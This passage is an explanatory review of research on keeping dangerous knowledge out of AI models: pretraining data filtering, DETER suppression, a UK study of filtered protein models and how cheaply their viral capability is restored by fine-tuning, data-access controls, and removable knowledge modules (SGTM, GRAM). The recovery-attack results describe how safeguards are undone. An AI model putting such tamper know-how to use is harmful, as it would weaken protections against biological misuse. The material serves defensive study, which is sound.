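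Filtering also has to start early, because applying it only after the first 40% of pretraining made it about ten times less effective. Since most of the benefit comes from the early part of training, a company that keeps its weights private could train one filtered model for the public, then teach a copy the missing subject for trusted users without a second full pretraining run. Rathi and Radford expect that teaching the model the missing subject would still be expensive for an attacker.

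### Whether a model must know harm to refuse it

Some researchers object that filtering may make a model harder to control, because a model that has never been trained on harmful text may not recognise it. Early evidence came from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), which found that filtering toxic text out of pretraining made a model less likely to produce such text, but also worse at identifying it.

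Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a related problem in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text for safety and trained one model only on the safest category. After refusal training and then ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics, this model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, while a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8%. Adding harmful material that another model had rewritten with context and warnings lowered the rate to 33.6%. It fell to 25.1% with examples of refusals, and to 20.0% with texts explaining why the requests were wrong. Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs careful exposure to harmful subjects and that censorship alone does not make it safe.

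Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further by adding toxic text on purpose. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The model trained with 10% toxic data was initially more toxic than the clean one, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. The team then steered the models' internal activity away from toxicity while the models generated text. Weak steering lowered the toxic-data model's score to 16.3, while strong steering lowered the clean model's score only to 19.8 and did more damage to its general language ability.

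Their explanation is that a model given few examples of a concept represents it in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so suppressing that concept also disturbs the others. More examples give the concept a more distinct representation, which is easier to suppress. But with more than 10% toxic data, the steered models became more toxic again.

If this applied to weapons knowledge, a developer should want the model to study the subject and then learn to refuse. O'Brien and colleagues propose that it does not apply, because toxicity is a propensity and virology is knowledge. A model can insult someone or try to comply with a harmful request without knowing any precise facts, and it can pick up these habits from almost any part of its corpus. But it needs particular facts to explain a laboratory technique correctly, and relatively few documents contain them. Filtering should therefore keep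 a model from learning those facts, but not from picking up the habits.

They tested half of this proposal on two models from Maini and colleagues, one trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text and one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering made the model only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of such answers. Circuit breaking worked well on both models. These results fit the distinction, but the contrasting evidence about knowledge comes from different models with a different filter, and none of these studies compared filtering the same corpus for a propensity with filtering it for a body of knowledge.

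The distinction also leaves open whether a filtered model can learn to refuse questions about the missing subject, since refusing is itself a behaviour. A developer may want it to refuse, because a model that makes up medical advice is also hazardous. Rathi and Radford therefore trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

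The model trained with token removal refused health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking gave slightly fewer correct refusals than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. It did somewhat better when the researchers had the models produce a single refusal marker instead of a written sentence, so the way they trained the refusals may be part of the problem.

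Rathi and Radford think the task is easy for a token-filtered model because it only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Recognising toxicity is harder, since abusive messages mostly consist of ordinary words. As evidence, they found that filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as unfiltered ones, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

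This answers the objection for a developer who wants the model to refuse a whole subject, but not for one who wants it to answer a vaccine researcher and refuse someone planning an attack. The filtered model lacks the knowledge to tell their questions apart or to give the researcher a useful answer. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is imprecise for dual-use subjects, and recommend it as one safeguard among several.

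### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Even better filtering only controls which text the model is trained on. DETER, described earlier, also takes occasional training steps that make the model worse at predicting the removed text. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with document filtering, token removal, and RMU applied to a filtered model. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers, in millions, each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

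| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering plus RMU | Token removal | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Only DETER became much more durable with scale, although Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression for the largest model and removed more tokens from the token-filtered model of the same size. At the largest size in the table, token removal took just over twice as much retraining to undo as document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply almost nine times as much. The models, the share of text removed and the fine-tuning all differed between the two studies, so the advantage of token removal under attack is much less certain than its advantage in preserving knowledge of biology.

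DETER's suppression step is simple gradient ascent, which changes the weights to raise the loss. Glarou and Jaggi tried six more elaborate objectives, such as pushing the model towards even predictions over all tokens, but none balanced durability and general ability better. Gradient ascent tends to damage a model badly when used after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it does less harm in DETER because ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and keeps repairing the model's other abilities.

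A higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that a capability is harder to recover. The algorithm that updates a model's weights keeps a running record of recent changes, and DETER uses separate records for learning and suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi trained their smallest model with a single record for both, its medical loss rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But the model needed no more fine-tuning to recover, and the damage to biology was much greater.

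Starting suppression later in pretraining made it more durable but somewhat reduced performance in biology. A 521-million-parameter model suppressed from the beginning needed 13.5 times as much retraining as a filtered one, compared with 16 times for a model suppressed only in the last 40% of training. Suppression alone also helped in the smallest model, but combining it with filtering worked better. Glarou and Jaggi did not test suppression together with token filtering, a combination that might offer the strengths of both.

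The method also makes the classifier's mistakes more harmful. If a document filter wrongly flags a biology paper, the model misses one paper. If the paper is also chosen for suppression, DETER trains the model to be worse at predicting it. Glarou and Jaggi limited this risk by suppressing only the most clearly medical 5% of the corpus, while filtering out 20%. They have not yet measured how a worse classifier would change the results. Classifiers are likely to be worse for weapons-related subjects, where expert labels are scarce.

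## Filtering undone for under $80: the UK study of protein models

Labelling errors are a smaller problem for models trained on biological sequences than for models trained on prose, because public databases record which organism most sequences come from. A developer can find the viral ones without a classifier that judges what a text is about. Filtering should therefore work well for biological models, and their developers already rely on it. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, reported how much filtering changes what a protein model can do and how much it costs to reverse that change.

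### Models trained on proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, one for each of the 20 standard kinds. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings, much as a chatbot trains on text. ESM-2, the family of models in the study, learns by filling gaps. The training software hides some of the amino acids in a protein, and the model guesses them from the ones it can still see. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, the loss is

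$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct amino acid. A model that guessed evenly among all 20 would have a loss of about 3.0. To do better, it has to pick up regularities in real proteins, for instance that two distant parts of a chain tend to change together because they touch when the protein folds. Researchers can then use the model to predict a protein's structure or the effect of a mutation. Other biological models apply the same idea to DNA.

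According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), which summarises the study, these models are smaller than frontier language models because developers train them almost entirely on biological data. Their size makes them easier to train, share and modify, and developers typically publish the weights. They are also dual-use, since a model that helps design treatments might help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

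Several of the safeguards described so far work poorly for protein models. Users enter a sequence without stating a purpose that could justify a refusal, and inference filters and unlearning offer little protection once the weights are public.

Two well-known models rely on filtering instead. The company EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3-open. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, other animals and plants). According to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, the team shared the model's weights, code and training data. The AI Security Institute notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely publish a model's weights.

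Filtering weakened both models. ESM3-open became noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. ScienceBlog reports that Evo 2 did no better than chance on some tests with the excluded viruses, and that the team described its output as "effectively random" when testers tried to get harmful viral proteins from it.

These checks covered the released models only before any further training. Other researchers had fine-tuned Evo 2 on excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use capabilities. But, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had returned. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also found that filtered DNA models could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases.

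### What filtering removed

Maiwald and colleagues solved the comparison problem by training filtered and unfiltered models from scratch, at sizes of 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They used four filters, each removing everything the previous one did and more. The first removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, the second from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the third from all viruses. The fourth also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. They did not train the largest model with the first two filters.

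The forget domain was viral proteins and the retain domain was all other proteins. The researchers tested each model on three standard tasks in protein research: guessing hidden amino acids, predicting how mutations affect a protein, and predicting which distant parts of a chain touch. A model's performance on viral proteins is only a loose proxy for danger, and no benchmark yet exists to convert these scores into a risk of harm.

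On the first task, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins at every model size. In the 650-million-parameter model, the broadest filter raised it by 0.161. The loss on other proteins never changed by more than 0.008, so the models evidently did not need viral proteins to learn about other proteins. This is a cleaner separation than anyone has achieved in a language model between, for example, virology and vaccine research, partly because the filter sorts proteins by where they came from rather than by how someone wants to use them.

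The researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest. With all viral proteins removed from training, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. That percentage is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 13% to 60%, because only 31 sets of measurements concerned viruses. On non-viral proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Filtering clearly lowered the mutation scores only in the two largest models.

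The effect on the third task was small. Accuracy on viral proteins fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points in the three largest models, while accuracy on other proteins rose slightly at some model sizes.

Averages also hide how uneven the losses were. Most of the decline came from the group of viruses that the unfiltered models had predicted best, where they had the most ability to lose. On mutations, this was the only group for which the researchers could be confident that the largest model had become worse. ESM-2 is worse at viral proteins than other protein models, so a filter often had little to remove, and a stronger family of models might lose more.

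Removing more data helped, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest but raised the viral loss only 1.6 times as much (by 0.161 instead of 0.102). The broadest filter still removed only 4.8% of the training proteins and did almost no damage elsewhere, so a developer who is unsure how much to filter has little reason to choose the narrowest.

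### What it cost to undo

The researchers then trained filtered models on the proteins they had removed. They counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size, a stricter standard than most tests of safeguards use. On average, the filtered models met this standard on both the hidden amino acid and mutation tests, although they remained somewhat below the unfiltered level on a few sets of mutation measurements.

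Maiwald and colleagues estimated the computing needed for this and its cost, assuming that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre processor, rents for $4 an hour. The table applies that rate to each size. The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Cost to recover hidden amino acids | Cost to recover mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
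| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The figures for hidden amino acids come from a group of viral proteins on which performance was slow to recover. At 650 million parameters, performance on other groups recovered with well under half as much computing.

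Recovery slightly worsened the models' performance on non-viral proteins. The 650-million-parameter model's loss on these proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, a larger change than filtering had caused but far smaller than the improvement on viral proteins. After further training on laboratory measurements, the recovered and unfiltered models scored within 0.001 of each other on new viral measurements, so the recovered ability seems as useful as the original.

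The price covers only processor time, not the skill needed to fine-tune a model or the work of finding and preparing the data. Reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter costs about as little, but O'Brien and colleagues could argue that suitable text is hard to assemble. That argument is much weaker for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public and the labels that make them easy to filter out also make them easy to find. For this reason, Maiwald and colleagues think it reasonable to ignore the cost of data, though they caution that this may not hold for other kinds of model.

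The researchers also tried only one straightforward way of retraining and think it plausible that cheaper attacks exist, so the minimum cost may be below $80. They withheld their models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code to limit misuse.

### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Larger models needed more tokens to recover from filtering, and each token also took more computing. Filtering leaves a larger model further behind an unfiltered model of its own size, so it has more to relearn. A larger model also learns more from each step of fine-tuning, and Maiwald and colleagues had expected this to outweigh the extra relearning, but it did not.

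The gap grows because unfiltered models improve quickly at viral proteins as they get larger, while filtered ones improve slowly. Rathi and Radford saw the same pattern when they filtered medicine out of language models. However, the fine-tuning needed to recover the filtered capability, as a share of pretraining, fell with size in the language models but rose in the protein models.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers set up pretraining. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning would be a smaller share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the share could rise only if larger models needed more fine-tuning tokens. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since among Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, the larger ones needed slightly fewer tokens. The difference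 between proteins and prose may also contribute. A language model trained without medical papers still learns about illness from novels and news reports, whereas the sequences left in a protein model's training data may contain little that helps it with viruses.

The rise in the number of tokens needed is also better established among the smaller protein models than between the two largest. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as the 650-million-parameter one, and recovering its ability to guess hidden amino acids took about 3 to 6 times as much computing, so the number of tokens may have risen, stayed level or even fallen a little. The researchers also trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

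The study's conclusion that the cost "could plausibly become a substantial obstacle" for much larger models calls for some caution. As model size grew 20-fold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, the cost of recovery rose between 32-fold and 83-fold. If it kept rising at that rate, restoring a protein model with 30 billion parameters would cost between about $700 and $2,400. This is a crude projection from three sizes of one type of model, but it suggests that protein models would have to become very much larger before the cost of computing alone deterred anyone.

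As *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues, making any such safeguard harder to remove stops helping once removal costs more than training the same model from scratch. The protein models are far from that limit. At every size, they recovered after training on less than 0.5% as many tokens as they had seen in pretraining.

The study may understate what filtering can do, because the researchers trained their models for less time than the original ESM-2 models were trained. In the two largest sizes, the gap on viral proteins was still widening when training stopped. Longer pretraining would probably make the filter more effective, and perhaps more expensive to undo.

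### Controlling the data

Maiwald and colleagues call filtering "moderately effective" at lowering performance on viral proteins, but not durable against someone with modest computing power and the right data. They suggest that controlling access to the models, or to the data that would restore this performance, may also be necessary.

Keeping a model private may not be enough if others can build a copy. On the day the protein study appeared, the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) described ReproBAIT, a test of whether AI agents can recreate biological tools from limited public information. The institute expects agents to get better at this, which would weaken any safeguard that depends on withholding a tool.

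The protein study's results are more encouraging for controlling data. When the researchers removed only some viruses from training, the models became worse at those viruses and changed little on the rest. Evidently, the models could not generalise from other viruses well enough to make up for the missing data. A filtered model should therefore remain poor at a particular group of viruses if an attacker cannot get data on that group.

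Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose a system of this kind that sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type might contribute to dangerous capabilities in a model. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Controls get stricter at higher levels, from recording who downloads the data to verifying users' identities, approving each use and screening people in advance.

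The most sensitive data would stay inside trusted research environments, secure computer systems that several health services already use for patient records. Approved scientists send in their code and take out only results that have passed a check. A scientist could train a model in such a system but might not be allowed to take out the weights. These systems are expensive, particularly with enough computing to train large models, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a shared one that small laboratories could use.

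They propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind both private companies and government-funded scientists. Their experience of earlier research oversight in the United States makes them wary of vague standards and slow committees, so researchers would be guaranteed a decision within a set time and could appeal it.

Developers decide for themselves which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who helped write the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses a real risk, so some developers make their best guess. Shared levels would give them a common list. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controlling the data needed for adversarial fine-tuning would reduce concern about publishing a model's weights, which would benefit open science.

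But their rules would apply only to newly created data. Most of the data needed to reverse a protein filter today is already on the open web and cannot be recalled, so the proposal would not have prevented the recovery that Maiwald and colleagues demonstrated. Its value depends on future data being considerably more useful for harm than what is already public.

Bloomfield and colleagues think it will be, because they expect laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to teach a model more about dangerous traits than sequences alone. They acknowledge this is an assumption. Some models already predict a virus's fitness from sequences without such measurements, and if that approach keeps improving, the levels would need revision. The protein study gives some reason for concern, since its models were trained only on sequences, yet the larger ones were better at predicting the effects of viral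 mutations.

How much data to restrict is also unsettled. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asks whether controls could focus on human pathogens or would have to cover broader sets of biological data. Narrow controls interfere with less research, but if models learn about each group of viruses mainly from that group's own data, narrow controls protect only against the groups whose data is restricted.

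Broad controls could do harm in an epidemic, when scientists everywhere need data on the new pathogen immediately. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But the data may be most valuable before anyone has established that the outbreak is significant, so somebody would need the authority to lift the restrictions within days, on incomplete evidence. Other countries would also need compatible rules, because restricting a dataset in one country offers little protection if a laboratory elsewhere posts an equivalent online.

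## Knowledge kept in removable modules: SGTM and GRAM

A company may want to offer a model with virology knowledge to vaccine laboratories but not to strangers. Controls on data limit who can teach a model virology, so they do not help if the company already has the data. Data filtering would require the company to pretrain two models. Gradient routing is meant to produce both versions from one training run by confining virology knowledge to a reserved part of the network, which the developer can delete from some copies.

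### Gradient routing and absorption

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method, which changes one step of ordinary training. To decide how to adjust the weights, the training software calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how a small change to it would affect the loss. Gradient routing multiplies each gradient by a mask that depends on the text before making the adjustment. In its simplest form,

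$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

where $\theta_j$ is a weight, $\eta$ is the step size and $L(x)$ is the loss on text $x$. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if that kind of text may change the weight and 0 if it may not. The whole network still helps predict the text, and the mask only limits where the network learns from it.

Gradient routing needs the same labels as data filtering, but Cloud and colleagues argue that labels are never complete and that gradient routing can also deal with text the labels miss. A document that a filter misses trains the whole network. With gradient routing, labelled virology text builds up features in the reserved part that help predict virology. When the model is later trained on unlabelled virology text, those features are already active and improve its predictions, which leaves less for the rest of the network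 to learn. Much of the knowledge in the unlabelled text therefore ends up in the reserved part too, and is removed when the developer deletes that part. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

In one small demonstration, researchers routed only the word "California" to a single position in a model's internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

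One experiment tested removal methods on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. The subject to be removed was trees and forests, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. When some of the stories that mentioned them were unlabeled, gradient routing removed the subject more thoroughly than filtering did. When all of them were labeled, filtering held up best against retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

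A test closer to dangerous knowledge used a model with 700 million parameters and a very crude label, a list of 20 tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part initially raised the loss by 1.69 on the biology papers released with WMDP, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and by 1.94 on general web text. The researchers then repaired the model with a little general text and tried to restore its biology by retraining it on two examples. After this, its loss was 0.18 higher than the original model's on biology and 0.03 higher on general text. The removal was therefore selective, but the remaining gap was small, and retraining on two examples is a very weak attack.

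In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) argues that the reserved part is the easiest place for a model to store dangerous facts, so the model has no need to store them anywhere else. A commenter replied that the learning signal passes back through the reserved weights and would probably teach the same material to earlier layers. Researchers can measure how much knowledge leaks out this way.

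### SGTM: removing biology from a Wikipedia model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) measured it for Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), an improved version of the method. The original version blocks gradients as they travel back through the network, which also disturbs the training of weights it was not meant to affect. SGTM calculates all the gradients as usual and then discards the unwanted ones, so its updates follow the formula above.

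SGTM sorts the training text into three groups. Text that a classifier confidently assigns to the forget domain updates only the weights reserved for that domain. For some of the text that the classifier confidently labels harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

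To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

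For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Some knowledge did escape, as the commenter said it would, but very little in this test. But Spanish is an easy case, because it shares far less vocabulary with English than virology does with the rest of biology.

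The main experiment trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The forget domain was biology, a harmless subject that made up 3.7% of the text, and the labels came from Wikipedia's automatic topic classifier. In each layer, the reserved part took up one of the 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

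For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment (the strict filter). They converted each loss into training compute, much as Rathi and Radford did with effective compute. In the table, a penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

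| Subject of the test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be forgotten) | about 95% | about 95% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did much less damage to the neighbouring sciences. It also removed more than the weak filter, probably because articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology, which SGTM could absorb and the weak filter left in the corpus. SGTM needed about 6% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability (the paper gives both 5% and 6%). It was further behind the filtered models in general ability, because they used the same compute to train on more general text and improved.

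Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data. The comparison included RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the text it is meant to forget.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
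| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 |

The original corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Restoring the SGTM model took about two thirds as much biology text, while restoring the RMU model took about a tenth as much. SGTM withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and its lead over the weak filter is too small to mean much. The size of RMU's disadvantage depends on the experiment. In Rathi and Radford's work on medicine, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, compared with more than six times here.

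A generally weaker model might also relearn more slowly, which would make SGTM look more durable than it is. The researchers checked this by starting from filtered models they had stopped training early, at about the same general ability as the SGTM model. The SGTM model still took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. Its biology loss fell faster at first, though, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only hidden.

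In principle, the same training run also produces a second model for trusted users, which keeps the reserved weights. In the main experiment, that model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%, because such a small part of the network had to learn the whole subject. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version that reserved more neurons and let biology text change some of the shared weights. Its compute penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version was more useful to a biologist before deletion than the main one, but it also kept more biology afterward.

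### GRAM: several modules from one training run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, set out to make both versions useful and to handle several subjects at once. The work, published in July 2026, came from the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules or GRAM, keeps an ordinary feed-forward block in each layer as a core and adds a small module beside it for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined block is

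$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input to the block, $E_1$ is the core and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each switch $m_i$ is 1 if that component is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. Someone who wants a model without virology sets the virology switch to 0 in every layer, or deletes the module.

When the model trains on virology text, it uses both the core and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from this text, while the core learns from it only some of the time, about half the time in the main experiments. This lets the core pick up useful general knowledge from virology papers, but updating it more often would leave more virology in it. When the model trains on general text, the software sometimes turns on a module at random, so that general ability does not depend on which modules are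 present.

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio. They first record how the loss of an ordinary model, trained on all the data, falls during training. If $s(\ell)$ is the number of steps that model needs to reach loss $\ell$, then

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\ell_{\text{tested}})}{s(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

where $\ell_{\text{tested}}$ is the tested model's loss on a subject and $\ell_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the ordinary model's final loss on it. Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps. If a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 12,000 steps, its compute ratio is 0.6. A good result is close to 1 on subjects the model should keep and as low as possible on those it should lose.

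Much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and the conventions of scientific writing, which it can learn from other text. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model knows 60% of virology. Roland and colleagues suspect that in small models, learning these general skills accounts for most of the improvement on any subject, which would keep the ratio high even if the model knew no virology.

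The first experiment used a model of 26 million parameters and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. One test story began with a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. With the module for alien encounters on, the model continued with a small glowing alien. With the module deleted, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

The table gives average compute ratios on the stories. It includes filtering and two alternatives, MaxEnt and LoRA. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over many tokens when it reads forget text. LoRA adds small adapters to a finished model. Here the researchers trained a model without the four topics, then added one adapter for each topic.

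| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM performed almost the same as filtering, while a short retraining undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. The adapters had the lowest scores on the removed topics but also on general stories, so part of the apparent removal came from the model being weaker overall.

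### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The data on these subjects came from broad collections of published research and code. The experiment measured how well the models predicted such text, which is only a loose proxy for danger.

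Roland and colleagues compared five versions of each model, one with none of the four subjects and four with a single subject each. Filtering required five training runs. GRAM produced all five versions in one run, using the same compute as one ordinary model. Its results came close to those of the filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept and on those removed. With its virology module on, the GRAM model had a compute ratio of about 0.98 for virology, so a trusted user would lose very little. This is a large improvement on SGTM's full version, although the models, data and measures all differed.

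They also tested absorption in models with 400 million parameters by removing the labels from a random half of the training data. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as general text and train on it. GRAM trained on it with every module on, so that the right module could learn from it without a label. After the researchers deleted the modules, the average compute ratio on the four subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the LoRA adapters, where lower means better removal. GRAM's general ability was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99 for filtering.

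This is GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering, but real labelling errors are rarely random. A classifier tends to miss text that looks unlike its labelled examples, and that text may also be less likely to activate the right module. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open question. Missing half the labels is also an extreme case. The keyword search behind *Deep Ignorance* missed very few relevant documents in testing, and GRAM would have less of an advantage with so few labels missing.

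To test how GRAM scales, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data in proportion. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With both methods, as in the earlier filtering experiments, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models still did better on those subjects than smaller ones, because they were more capable overall.

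The results for the largest models are less certain because the researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did better than expected on virology with the module on. The researchers attribute this to a change in how their software combined batches of text, and their chart includes a guess at what the result should have been.

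### One model for different users

As Roland and colleagues explain, companies usually grant or refuse access to a whole model, so a customer either gets everything it can do or has to use a weaker one. Modules would let a company control access to each subject separately. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology, while other users get the same model without it. With the module off, even a successful jailbreak should extract little virology knowledge.

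Four modules that can each be on or off give $2^4 = 16$ configurations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. Nardo lists 15 categories of knowledge that a developer might want to control, and covering every combination would require 32,768 filtered models. Avoiding these extra runs depends on GRAM's modules working together, even though no more than one is ever on during labelled training. When Roland and colleagues turned on all four modules, virology performance stayed the same, whereas turning on all four LoRA adapters made the model worse at every subject. In the children's stories, GRAM also worked with up to 20 modules, although removal became slightly less effective as the number grew.

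A company could also grant partial access. Roland and colleagues replaced the on-off switch with a number between 0 and 1. As they raised the number, performance on the subject rose steadily and general ability stayed the same. Nardo suggests using partial settings to monitor how much a model's behaviour depends on a particular kind of knowledge.

For an open-weights release, the developer would delete the modules before publishing. This is safer than the adapter-based unlearning described earlier, because GRAM's modules contain the knowledge itself and users cannot turn on modules that are missing from the download. The developer could publish the reduced model and keep the full one for trusted customers, producing both from the same training run.

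At best, restoring the capability in the published model would be about as hard as restoring it in a filtered one, so someone with suitable text might still need little computing to do it. Shilov and colleagues also expect SGTM, like filtering, to offer weak protection when a user puts the missing information in the prompt, and the same probably applies to GRAM. The company's own copy would need strong protection, because anyone who stole the full weights would get every module.

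### Reasons for caution

A developer might not need GRAM to get most of these benefits. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, LoRA adapters matched GRAM on most measures with the same training compute. They are also easier to adopt, since a developer can pretrain on filtered text and add the adapters afterwards. GRAM did better only when the researchers combined subjects or removed labels, and Roland and colleagues say that two isolated experiments cannot show whether those advantages hold in general. They also note that small amounts of specialist text favour LoRA, because a small adapter may not have room for much more. A company with billions of tokens of biology text might see a larger difference between the two methods.

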